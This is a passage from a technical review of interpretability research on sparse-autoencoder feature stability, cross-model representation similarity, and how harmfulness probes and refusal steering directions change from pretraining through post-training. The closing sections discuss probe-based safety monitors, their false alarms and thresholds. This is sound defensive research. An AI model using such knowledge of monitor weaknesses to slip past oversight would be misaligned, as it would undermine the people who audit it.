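Delisle and Tan propose correcting this by removing PC1 from the activations before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The language model still receives the PC1 component it needs for its attention sinks, but the SAE no longer uses features to represent it. In the seven models where important features had been less reproducible than average, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

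The SAEs also became more accurate, but usually only slightly. Error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models. After the correction, replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed its predictions 44% less. In DINOv2, an SAE had left 1.3% of the total variance and 34.3% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, and the correction reduced the unexplained share outside PC1 only to 33.3%.

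When researchers rank an existing SAE's features by importance, they can leave out those whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excludes less than 4% of the features and works about as well, with 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurring. Leaving out the first token is simpler, but it doesn't work for every model. It reduces PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen.

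The researchers tested whether the new rankings pick more useful features by editing five of a model's top 50 features to try to switch its choice between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After they excluded features aligned with PC1, it worked 9% of the time in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia and 4% in Qwen. In Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant, it worked about 65% of the time with either ranking.

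The correction hardly changes how well probes perform. Classifiers that used 20 SAE features to detect properties such as a review's sentiment differed by less than one percentage point on average with and without it. The correction also doesn't make whole dictionaries reproducible, since only 44% to 68% of all features recur whether or not it is applied.

Some of the instability also depends on how researchers measure importance. Setting a feature to zero breaks the cancellation completely. When the researchers instead replaced each active value with another positive value of the same feature, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred without any correction, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did.

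The correction matters more for some published SAEs than for others. The error outside PC1 is typically 1.02 to 1.05 times the total error in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, but 2.1 times in Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope, the factor is about 99 on unfiltered activations but falls to about 1.03 after removing the longest 0.8%, which its developers also filtered out in training.

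## Matching representations and features across models

Researchers compare two models by how they arrange the same inputs, or by which individual features activate on the same inputs. They can't compare the activations number by number, because the activations may differ in size and even two training runs of the same design put different information in the same position. Scores from either method need a baseline, because unrelated models can score well above 0 and two analyses of the same model can score well below 1.

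### Measuring the similarity of whole spaces

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the score that separated MAE from DINO and MoCo v3, starts from both models' activations for the same $n$ inputs. After subtracting each model's mean activation, researchers take the dot product of every pair of inputs. This produces a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns for each model, $K$ for the first and $L$ for the second. Linear CKA treats each table as one long list and takes the cosine between them:

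$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

Rotating a model's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves the score unchanged, but stretching them along one direction changes it, even though a linear probe could adapt to the stretch.

Two models can have a high CKA and still represent a concept differently. For example, one model might encode the four coloured shapes as (shape, colour, product) and another as (shape, colour). In the first, each item has a dot product of 3 with itself and −1 with every other item. In the second, each item has a dot product of 2 with itself, −2 with the item that differs in both properties, and 0 with the other two. The CKA is 32/√(48 × 32), or 0.82, but the parallelism of shape is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

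Nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information because it depends only on the order of the distances from each input to the others, not their size. For each input, researchers list the $k$ closest inputs in each model and count how many appear on both lists. If six of a beagle photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, that photograph scores 0.6. The overall score is the average over all inputs.

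### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They surveyed earlier evidence of convergence and showed that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between inputs in their representations become more similar. If this trend led to full agreement, the training objective would eventually stop affecting the representations.

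Some of the apparent convergence comes from the similarity measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the chance level of CKA rises with model width. For $n$ inputs, two unrelated sets of random $d$-dimensional vectors have a CKA of roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 for a width of 768 and 0.80 for a width of 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still tends to be higher for wider models. The chance level for the overlap between sets of $k$ nearest neighbours is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

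Greater depth also inflates the scores. Researchers rarely know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 12-layer and a 32-layer model give 384 comparisons, and the highest of 384 chance scores tends to exceed the highest of 100.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that the photograph of a dog might meet the text about a bridge, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled analyses exceed, the corrected score is

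$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0, \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

The correction reduces a raw score of 0.6 to 0.2 if $\tau$ is 0.5. They applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts, and asked how strongly similarity rises with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
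| Procrustes distance (what remains after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

A version of CKA that considers only short distances showed no similarity after the correction. The models therefore have the same inputs as neighbours, but the distances between those inputs differ. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker form of convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

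*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that such comparisons change two things at once. The local measures compare relations, such as which points are near each other, while the global ones also depend on the geometry. The important contrast could therefore be between relations and distances rather than between local and global structure. The result for short distances supports this reading because the agreement disappeared even though the measure was local.

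Shared neighbourhoods are weak evidence that two models share concept directions. If one model places years along a straight line and another places them along a gentle arc, each year has the same neighbours in both, but only the first model represents the years along a single direction.

### Similarity and the training objective

The vision models in this test included MAE, DINOv2, CLIP and supervised classifiers, but the analysis focused on capability. Ciernik and colleagues (2025) studied the objective more directly in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. They computed the CKA of all 2,016 pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, which ranged from everyday objects to flowers and medical images. For each pair of datasets, they then correlated the two lists of scores. A high correlation between a flower dataset and a medical one,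 for example, means that models with relatively similar representations of flowers also have relatively similar representations of medical images.

The average correlation was 0.756. It was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, and lowest between models trained on captions and models trained on class labels. Architecture and size had less influence. Caption-trained models were the most similar to one another. Self-supervised models were less similar, but their relative similarities changed little from one dataset to the next.

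The cause is harder to establish because the models' objectives and training data vary together. Only caption-trained models were trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was a supervised classifier. Ciernik and colleagues also point out that self-supervised tasks are very diverse. A diverse group contains both very similar and very different pairs of models, so its similarity scores are widely spread, and a given amount of noise lowers their correlation less than it would if the scores were close together. The self-supervised group also combines view-matching and reconstruction models, so its results don't separate the effects of those two objectives.

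The link between capability and similarity also depended on the dataset. Many pairs of accurate models had low CKA on ImageNet, but accurate models were nearly always alike on single-domain datasets, such as flowers. This may be because fewer features help distinguish such similar classes.

### Shared attributes with different weights

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, connect the Platonic hypothesis to the linear representation hypothesis. They model the activation for an input $x$ as

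$$f(x) = A\,(z \odot m) + \text{noise}$$

The list $z$ has a 1 for each attribute the input has and a 0 for every other attribute. The list $m$ gives each attribute a weight, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the columns of $A$ are the attributes' directions. All models share the same $z$, but the weights, directions and noise depend on how each model was built and trained.

Suppose every input has ten equally weighted attributes, and the attributes' directions are perpendicular. The cosine between two inputs is the share of attributes they have in common, which might be 0.8 for two dogs and 0.1 for a dog and a bridge. A model with somewhat different weights would produce different cosines, but the two dogs would still be much closer to each other than either is to the bridge. Bangachev and colleagues prove that inputs with enough attributes in common must be close whenever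 the noise and the overlap between directions are small. Exact distances can still vary, which would explain why models share neighbourhoods but not distances.

To test the idea, they trained SAEs on the activations of many vision and language models. The SAEs' sparse codes were often more similar across images and text than the original activations were. Subtracting the mean activation and scaling all vectors to the same length also made models more alike, as one would expect if each model adds its own constant vector to all its activations. For single words, similarity between language models and text embedding models increased with the word's frequency. This fits noise that shrinks with the square root of frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the noise. Merullo and colleagues likewise found that models represented common facts more linearly than rare ones.

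These tests compare tables of similarities between inputs, so they don't match individual features across models. The formula also treats attributes as present or absent, so it doesn't describe concepts arranged in a circle, such as the months. Bangachev and colleagues suggest that models with the same objective are more alike because the objective influences the weights and directions. If so, changing the objective might leave a concept's direction in place but make it too weak to distinguish from noise.

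### A common prediction task

Another way to study convergence is to give different models the same task. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, using world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. A frozen image encoder turns each video frame into activations, and a six-layer transformer, the predictor, learns to predict the next frame's activations from earlier frames and actions. The predictors all had the same design, but their encoders were DINOv2, SigLIP, MAE or ResNet (a convolutional network).

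The researchers compared each predictor's activations with those of a fully trained DINOv2 predictor, which they chose because it planned well. In most of the five simulated environments, neighbour overlap rose for SigLIP and MAE over ten passes through the data. It stayed low for ResNet.

The predictors might have inherited this similarity from their encoders, so Li and colleagues also measured the overlap between the encoders. After one training pass, the predictors usually overlapped less with each other than the encoders did, but their overlap had often risen again by the tenth pass. The predictors didn't generally become more like their own encoders during this rise, so training had created a new similarity between the predictors.

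This is good evidence that a common task can bring contrastive and masked features closer together. But part of the rise only made up for the earlier fall, which is weaker than converging beyond the encoders' original similarity. Longer training also didn't raise the overlap steadily. Each predictor predicted its own encoder's features, so the predictors learned about the same events through different targets. ResNet's separation could come from its architecture or from having features poorly suited to this purpose. It succeeded in 26% of trials on a pushing task, compared with 72% for MAE and 90% for the smallest DINOv2.

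In a further test, the researchers connected layers from two different predictors with a small trained MLP, and planning still worked well for several pairs. Because an MLP is non-linear, this shows that one predictor can use another's information after a non-linear conversion, but not that their concept directions correspond.

### A universal sparse autoencoder

Scores for whole spaces don't identify which concepts two models share. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed this by training one dictionary for three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify ImageNet. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one sparse code with 6,144 entries. Each training step works as follows:

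1. Pick one of the models at random and take its last-layer activations for a batch of image patches.
2. Use that model's encoder to turn each activation into a code, keeping only the largest entries and setting the others to zero.
3. Use all three decoders to reconstruct all three models' activations for the same patches from this one code.
4. Add up the three reconstruction errors and adjust the chosen model's encoder and decoder to reduce the total.

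If the step starts from model $i$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \lVert A^{(j)} - Z^{(i)} D^{(j)} \rVert$$

where $A^{(j)}$ contains the activations of model $j$, $Z^{(i)}$ the codes computed from model $i$, and $D^{(j)}$ the directions in model $j$'s decoder. Suppose entry 12 comes to stand for dog faces. Each decoder then has its own direction for entry 12, and a dog's face should activate that entry whichever model supplies the activation.

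Thasarathan and colleagues could partly reconstruct each model's activations from another model's code, so the three models share information. More than 1,000 entries were active about equally often in all three, but they could have been active on different patches. The researchers therefore also measured how often an entry active in one model was active in the other two on the same patch. For each model's 1,000 most important entries, the average was 27% in DINOv2, 33% in the ViT and 34% in SigLIP.

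Entries that were often active together also contributed more to the reconstructions, with a correlation of 0.63. Some of this correlation is automatic, because an entry that is active more often is more likely to be active at the same time as the others and has a higher average activation, which is part of the importance score.

A few entries were active almost entirely in one model. Those specific to DINOv2 responded to converging perspective lines, tilted views and other signs of depth, which fits its strong results on depth. Those specific to SigLIP responded to both an object and its written name, such as a star shape and the word "star". These differences fit the training objectives, since SigLIP learned from captions and DINOv2 from views and hidden patches, but the models' training images also differed.

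To test whether ordinary training yields the same concepts, the researchers trained a separate SAE on each model and paired its directions one-to-one with that model's directions in the universal SAE. The last column covers only the 1,000 concepts most often active in all three models at once.

| Model | Concepts with a cosine above 0.5 | Average cosine, 1,000 most shared concepts |
|---|---|---|
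| DINOv2 | 26% | 0.65 |
| Supervised ViT | 38% | 0.52 |
| SigLIP | 23% | 0.40 |

Each row compares two dictionaries for the same model, so these cosines don't measure how similar DINOv2 is to SigLIP. Widely shared concepts seem easier for an ordinary SAE to find. But most concepts in the full dictionary have no close counterpart, so Thasarathan and colleagues infer that universal training may find concepts that separate training misses.

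That inference needs a stronger baseline than the random vectors used, none of which reached a cosine of 0.5. A second ordinary SAE trained on the same model would be a more informative baseline, because it too would differ from the first SAE. The universal loss also favours concepts that help reconstruct activations in all three models, so the number of shared entries partly reflects the training method.

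### Which dimensions recur across vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for recurring concepts without training the models' dictionaries together. They ran 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects from 1,854 categories. For each model, they made a table $S$ of the similarities between all pairs of photographs and approximated it as

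$$S \approx WW^\top$$

where $W$ has one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column is a dimension that gives every photograph a weight. One dimension might have high weights for animals, and another for red objects.

They then paired each model's dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model and scored each pair by its squared cosine. With four photographs, for example, the dimensions (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) score 0.25, even though a photograph's weight on one gives no information about its weight on the other. They corrected for such chance overlap by shuffling the photographs. A dimension's universality is its average corrected score across the other models.

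The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Independent runs on the same model had a median score of 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached about 64% of this practical ceiling. Most models had both widely shared and model-specific dimensions.

Meaning was the best predictor of whether a dimension recurred across models. Human raters who looked at each dimension's highest-weighted photographs found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% reflected a shared type of object or idea, sometimes together with a similar appearance. Universality also correlated at 0.63 with how well object category explained a dimension's weights. Less universal dimensions were just as important as more universal ones for reconstructing a model's similarity table.

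Neither a model's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted its average universality. Mahner and colleagues also compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect:

| What varied | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 ImageNet classifiers | No significant effect |
| Visual task | 23 ResNet-50 networks with the same training images | Clear effect, about 60% of the variation |
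| Contrastive or other self-supervised objective | 10 ResNet-50 networks | Contrastive higher, not significant (p = 0.065) |
| View matching, caption matching or both | 9 image transformers | Caption matching lower, not significant (p = 0.43) |
| ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K | 12 models | No difference |

They conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. This conclusion goes further than the evidence supports for the training objective. In the second row, which is the largest comparison of objectives, the objective had a clear effect. Networks trained to recognise objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on three-dimensional and other geometric tasks, and then those trained on two-dimensional tasks. The contrastive models in the third row scored nearly two standard deviations above the others. That difference was not significant, but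 with only ten models this is weak evidence that the objective has no effect.

The networks in the second row all had low universality. Their averages for each type of task were between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set. Narrow training data can also lower universality. In a separate group of four models, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored about 0.10.

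Mahner and colleagues suggest that the shared dimensions reflect the visual world itself. The more universal a model's dimensions were, the better it predicted activity in a visual area of macaque brains (a correlation of 0.74) and human judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76). Training models to match human similarity judgements also raised universality in eight of nine cases. However, photographs of everyday objects suit dimensions based on object categories, and other images might favour different ones. A dimension here is a pattern of weights over photographs, so finding it in several models doesn't establish that each model encodes the concept as a direction.

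### Two SAEs trained on the same model

Besides massive activations, different random starting weights can also lead two SAEs trained on the same model to learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in these weights. With dictionaries of 131,000 features on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features.

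The figure varies a lot between set-ups. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs with about 16,000 features each on a middle layer of GPT-2. It counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half the features were stable (recurring in at least 95% of the others), and about 10% were unstable (recurring in at most 5%).

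The type of SAE makes a large difference. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest activations for each token, JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature, and older ReLU SAEs are trained with a penalty on total activation.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
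| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The universal SAE for vision models is a TopK type, so some of its mismatch with separately trained SAEs probably comes from this instability.

Unstable features often span the same subspace in every SAE, although the individual directions differ. For example, if some activations vary within a plane, one SAE could describe them with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can produce any point in the plane using positive amounts of two neighbouring directions. The highest cosine similarity between directions from the two sets is 0.5, so no feature would count as recurring even though both sets span the same plane.

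Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features from the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

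A simple count of matching features also gives too much weight to unimportant ones. Removing stable features from GPT-2's reconstructed activations did more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words, while stable ones more often represented phrases and broader meanings. When the researchers repeated the experiment on an untrained GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared. Automatic descriptions of the untrained model's features could still score well, so a plausible description is not evidence that a feature will recur.

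The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B's activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. They counted two features as a match only if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7. With a variant of TopK, the share of matching features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has learned reproducible features.

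### Differences between objectives beyond the baseline

A low match rate between the SAE features of two models has to be judged against the match rate between two SAEs trained on the same model. If two SAEs trained on one model from different random initializations share 30% of their features, and SAEs trained on two different models share 24% by an equivalent test, the match rate across models is 80% of what would be expected if the models were identical. Reading the 24% as 76% disagreement would greatly exaggerate the difference between the models.

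None of the studies of vision models allows this calculation for training objectives. The 23% to 38% overlap for the universal SAE was measured between dictionaries within a model, at a cosine threshold of 0.5. The 30% for Llama and the 75% for GPT-2 come from other models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so subtracting one figure from another would be meaningless. A proper test would require training several models with each objective from different random starts, fitting several SAEs to each model, and comparing matches within and between objectives.

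Even so, random variation is unlikely to explain all the differences. In the comparison of 23 networks with the same architecture and images, the training task had a large effect on how many of a network's dimensions recurred in the others. DINOv2 has more specific concepts for depth and SigLIP for written words, as their training would predict, and random initialisation should not consistently produce this difference. The most plausible explanation is that concepts tied to object categories recur under many objectives, while geometry, written text and fine visual detail depend more on what the model had to learn. The size of the remaining mismatch is unknown, but it is probably much smaller than raw feature counts suggest, because those counts treat arbitrary choices of features as disagreement. Comparing subspaces, or fitting an affine map between two models' activations, avoids this problem.

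Most direct matching between language models has compared models trained with the same objective. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore et al., 2025) paired SAE features from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B by how strongly their activations correlated on the same text. It then compared the paired features with SVCCA, which averages the correlations between the best-matching weighted sums of two sets of variables. The SVCCA score reached 0.73 in the middle layers, against about 0.02 for random pairs. A measure that compares distances between features peaked at only 0.22, so here too the similarity was much greater in structure that a linear map can align than in distances. Both models are autoregressive and belong to the same family, so 0.73 is a reference point for models with a common objective. No one has yet measured the corresponding figure for a masked and an autoregressive model with matched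 data and size.

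## Harmfulness, truth and refusal directions from pretraining through post-training

A chat model starts as a copy of its base model, so researchers can apply a base model's probe or steering vector to it without first aligning the two models' activations. Post-training then changes the weights in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the autoregressive objective but trains on example answers, and distillation is SFT on answers written by a stronger model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well, for example because a program has confirmed they are correct.

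### Harmfulness probes on an untrained network

The developers of OLMo 3 7B published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage of its training, including the random weights it started with. At each checkpoint, researchers can subtract the mean activation for ordinary instructions from the mean activation for harmful requests, then score new prompts by how far they lie along that direction. For seven types of harm, the AUC was already around 0.9 or higher at the start of training. The network had not yet learned anything about harm, so some other difference between the prompts must explain these early results.

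If a direction separates harmful from harmless prompts in an untrained network, the most likely explanation is that the prompts use different words. An untrained network gives every token its own random vector, and a prompt's activation is roughly a weighted sum of these vectors. If "weapon" appears mostly in the harmful prompts and "poem" mostly in the harmless ones, the direction contains the vector for "weapon" minus the vector for "poem". A new prompt that mentions a weapon then gets a high score, as it would from a program that counts words.

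Rewording the test prompts lowered the early AUC to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some types of harm, but it stayed near 1 for violence and privacy violations. The scores were plausible only when researchers compared harmful requests with benign versions that kept the same sentence structure. The untrained network then scored close to chance, and the AUC mostly rose with training. Paraphrasing the benign versions raised the early scores again, because the two classes now differed in phrasing.

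A high score can also occur by chance in a trained network. When researchers randomly assigned the labels "safe" and "unsafe", the average AUC was 0.51, but individual runs at later checkpoints scored far above and below that.

Harmfulness directions from about step 80,000 of pretraining onwards still separated the two classes in the finished chat model, while those from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked during pretraining but got worse after post-training. The directions changed most between the base model and SFT, and most of that change persisted through the later stages. The directions for all seven types of harm changed at the same times, so much of the change probably affected the whole activation space and was not specific to harm.

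In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured such general changes using an effective number of dimensions, the exponential of an entropy like the one Skean and colleagues used. If the variance is spread equally over four directions, for instance, this number is 4. In OLMo-2 and Pythia models, it fell quickly at the start of pretraining, grew two- or threefold, then fell again as variance became concentrated in fewer directions.

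In a family of 8-billion-parameter models, the effective number of dimensions continued to change during post-training. SFT and DPO increased it, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers reduced it. This suggests that the post-training objective matters, but each stage also used different data and started from the previous stage's model.

### Readable before causal

A direction that separates two classes may not affect the model's behavior. In OLMo 3 7B, steering the finished chat model with harmfulness directions from the earliest checkpoints either made its text incoherent or had no reliable effect on refusals. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards had modest, predictable effects, and directions from post-trained checkpoints had much larger ones. Moving activations towards "harmful" made the model refuse far more often, but moving them the other way reduced refusals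 only a little, which suggests that harmfulness is one of several things that lead to a refusal.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested the difference between reading and steering in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. The tasks were controlled contrasts between answers, some of them with distracting cues or a misleading prior expectation. Xun trained a probe to read the right answer from the activations, then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the change in the model's preference for that answer. The effect $e$ was compared with the effects of random directions of the same length:

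$$z = \frac{e - \text{mean of random effects}}{\text{standard deviation of random effects}}$$

For example, if the probe's direction changes the answer score by 0.010, and random directions change it by 0 on average with a standard deviation of 0.004, $z$ is 2.5.

The probes had an AUC of at least 0.99 from step 1,000 in every model, but the models' outputs took much longer to reflect the answer. In the largest model, the AUC of the output scores rose from 0.52 to 0.91, passing 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. Steering had almost no effect, with $z$ between −2 and 2 in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Four of the other five values were negative, all within the first 2,000 steps, and the only positive one disappeared by the next checkpoint.

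Xun describes this as representations becoming readable before they become causal, but steering was still ineffective at the end of training. With 48 tests and a threshold of 2, about two results would cross the threshold by chance, so the five exceptions are weak evidence. In the two largest models, measurement noise was also about twice the largest effect found anywhere, so small effects could have gone unnoticed.

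The near-perfect probes call for the same caution as the OLMo harmfulness probes, because the first checkpoint was at step 1,000. Without an untrained network for comparison, we can't tell how much of the answer a probe could read from the wording alone. A probe that relies on wording would give a poor steering vector. The study is good evidence that high probe accuracy does not imply that the probe's direction can control the model, but its tasks were far simpler than safety concepts, and it tried only one way of steering.

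### Moving a harmfulness probe to a successor model

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests whether a harmfulness probe still works after post-training. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied each probe unchanged to two models post-trained from its base model: the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model, and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1.

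The training prompts came from XSTest, which uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, so the two are hard to tell apart by counting words. For instance, it pairs a question about how to kill a Python process with one about how to kill a person. It has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts of 18 types. Tsatsos merged the types into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training. The probes were logistic regressions on the average activation of a prompt's last eight tokens.

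Tsatsos also measured the angle between the two models' safety directions, meaning the mean activation for unsafe prompts minus the mean for safe ones.

| Base model | AUC on the base model | Change on the distilled model | Rotation | Change on the chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
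| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The directions rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On 1,974 prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. Because XSTest has only eight test groups, a somewhat larger loss there is possible. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the confidence interval extends down to −0.045, and Tsatsos notes that the intervals are too narrow because the training sets overlap. The results agree across four families and two sets of prompts, which is stronger evidence than any single figure.

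Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than average. Distillation rotated most of them about as much as the safety direction, and it rotated the direction for prompt length more in all four families. A rotation of 30° to 35° therefore seems to be a general effect of this distillation, not one specific to safety.

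### Why a 30° rotation costs so little

Suppose a probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two normal distributions with equal spread, and their means are $d$ standard deviations apart. The difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe one has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

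where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the activations form two round clouds and the line between their centres turns by an angle $\theta$ without changing length, the old probe measures a separation of only $d\cos\theta$. With $d = 3$, this gives:

| Rotation | Separation along the old probe | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.983 |
| 17° | 2.87 | 0.979 |
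| 30° | 2.60 | 0.967 |
| 35° | 2.46 | 0.959 |
| 60° | 1.50 | 0.856 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.500 |

The cosine changes slowly at small angles, and well-separated classes can lose some separation before many prompts change order. Less accurate probes start with less separation, so one with an AUC of 0.90 would fall to about 0.87 after a 30° rotation.

The real probes did better than this rule predicts. The predicted values in the next table were calculated by taking the AUC of a new probe trained on the distilled model and multiplying its separation by the cosine of the measured angle.

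| Distilled from | New probe | Old probe, predicted | Old probe, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.881 | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.930 | 0.886 | 0.897 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.923 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.958 | 0.932 | 0.942 |

A safety direction can rotate without making an old probe less accurate. Suppose the classes stay 3 units apart along the first axis, which the old probe uses, and training adds a difference of 1.73 along a second axis. The safety direction turns by 30°, but the old probe still has an AUC of 0.983. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on both axes, a new probe can use the added difference to reach a separation of 3.46, and the old probe keeps 87% of that, as the cosine rule predicts. If the standard deviation on the second axis is 5 instead, the added difference helps so little that a new probe reaches only 3.02, and the old one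 keeps 99% of that.

This would explain two of Tsatsos's findings. In all eight cases, new probes trained on the successors had a higher AUC than the base model's probe had on the base model, which fits an added difference between the classes. The base model's probes also kept 88% to 98% of the available separation in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. The second finding is tentative because it rests on four averages and did not hold consistently in the chat models.

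### What the probe reads, and its false alarms

A transferred probe is useful only if the original probe was good. Tsatsos compared the probes with a classifier that used only short sequences of characters in the prompt. On XSTest, the classifier had an AUC of 0.728, while the probes had 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, a new dataset of toxic prompts and benign prompts that sound harmful, the classifier had 0.640, while the probes had 0.747, 0.669, 0.702 and 0.840. The probes detected something beyond the wording, but for Llama-3.1-8B the advantage on OR-Bench was only 0.03.

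At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. When Tsatsos compared the toxic prompts with those ordinary instructions instead, every probe had an AUC of at least 0.944. The OLMo harmfulness test used this easier kind of comparison, so it doesn't measure the probes' main weakness, which is flagging benign prompts that sound harmful.

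The AUC also doesn't show a change in false alarms, which matters to anyone running a monitor. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if post-training raises every score by the same amount, even though more prompts then cross the threshold. Thresholds did not transfer between datasets either. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. An auditor can keep the probe's weights for a new model but should set a new threshold and measure the false alarms again.

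Tsatsos could not test reinforcement learning properly because, in an earlier run, models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone had barely changed. Their activations had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. The distilled models kept the next-token objective yet changed much more, with cosines of 0.79 to 0.96. This comparison covers only one recipe of each kind, but it suggests that the training objective alone is a poor guide to how much a model's representations will change.

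### Truth directions transfer better than refusal directions

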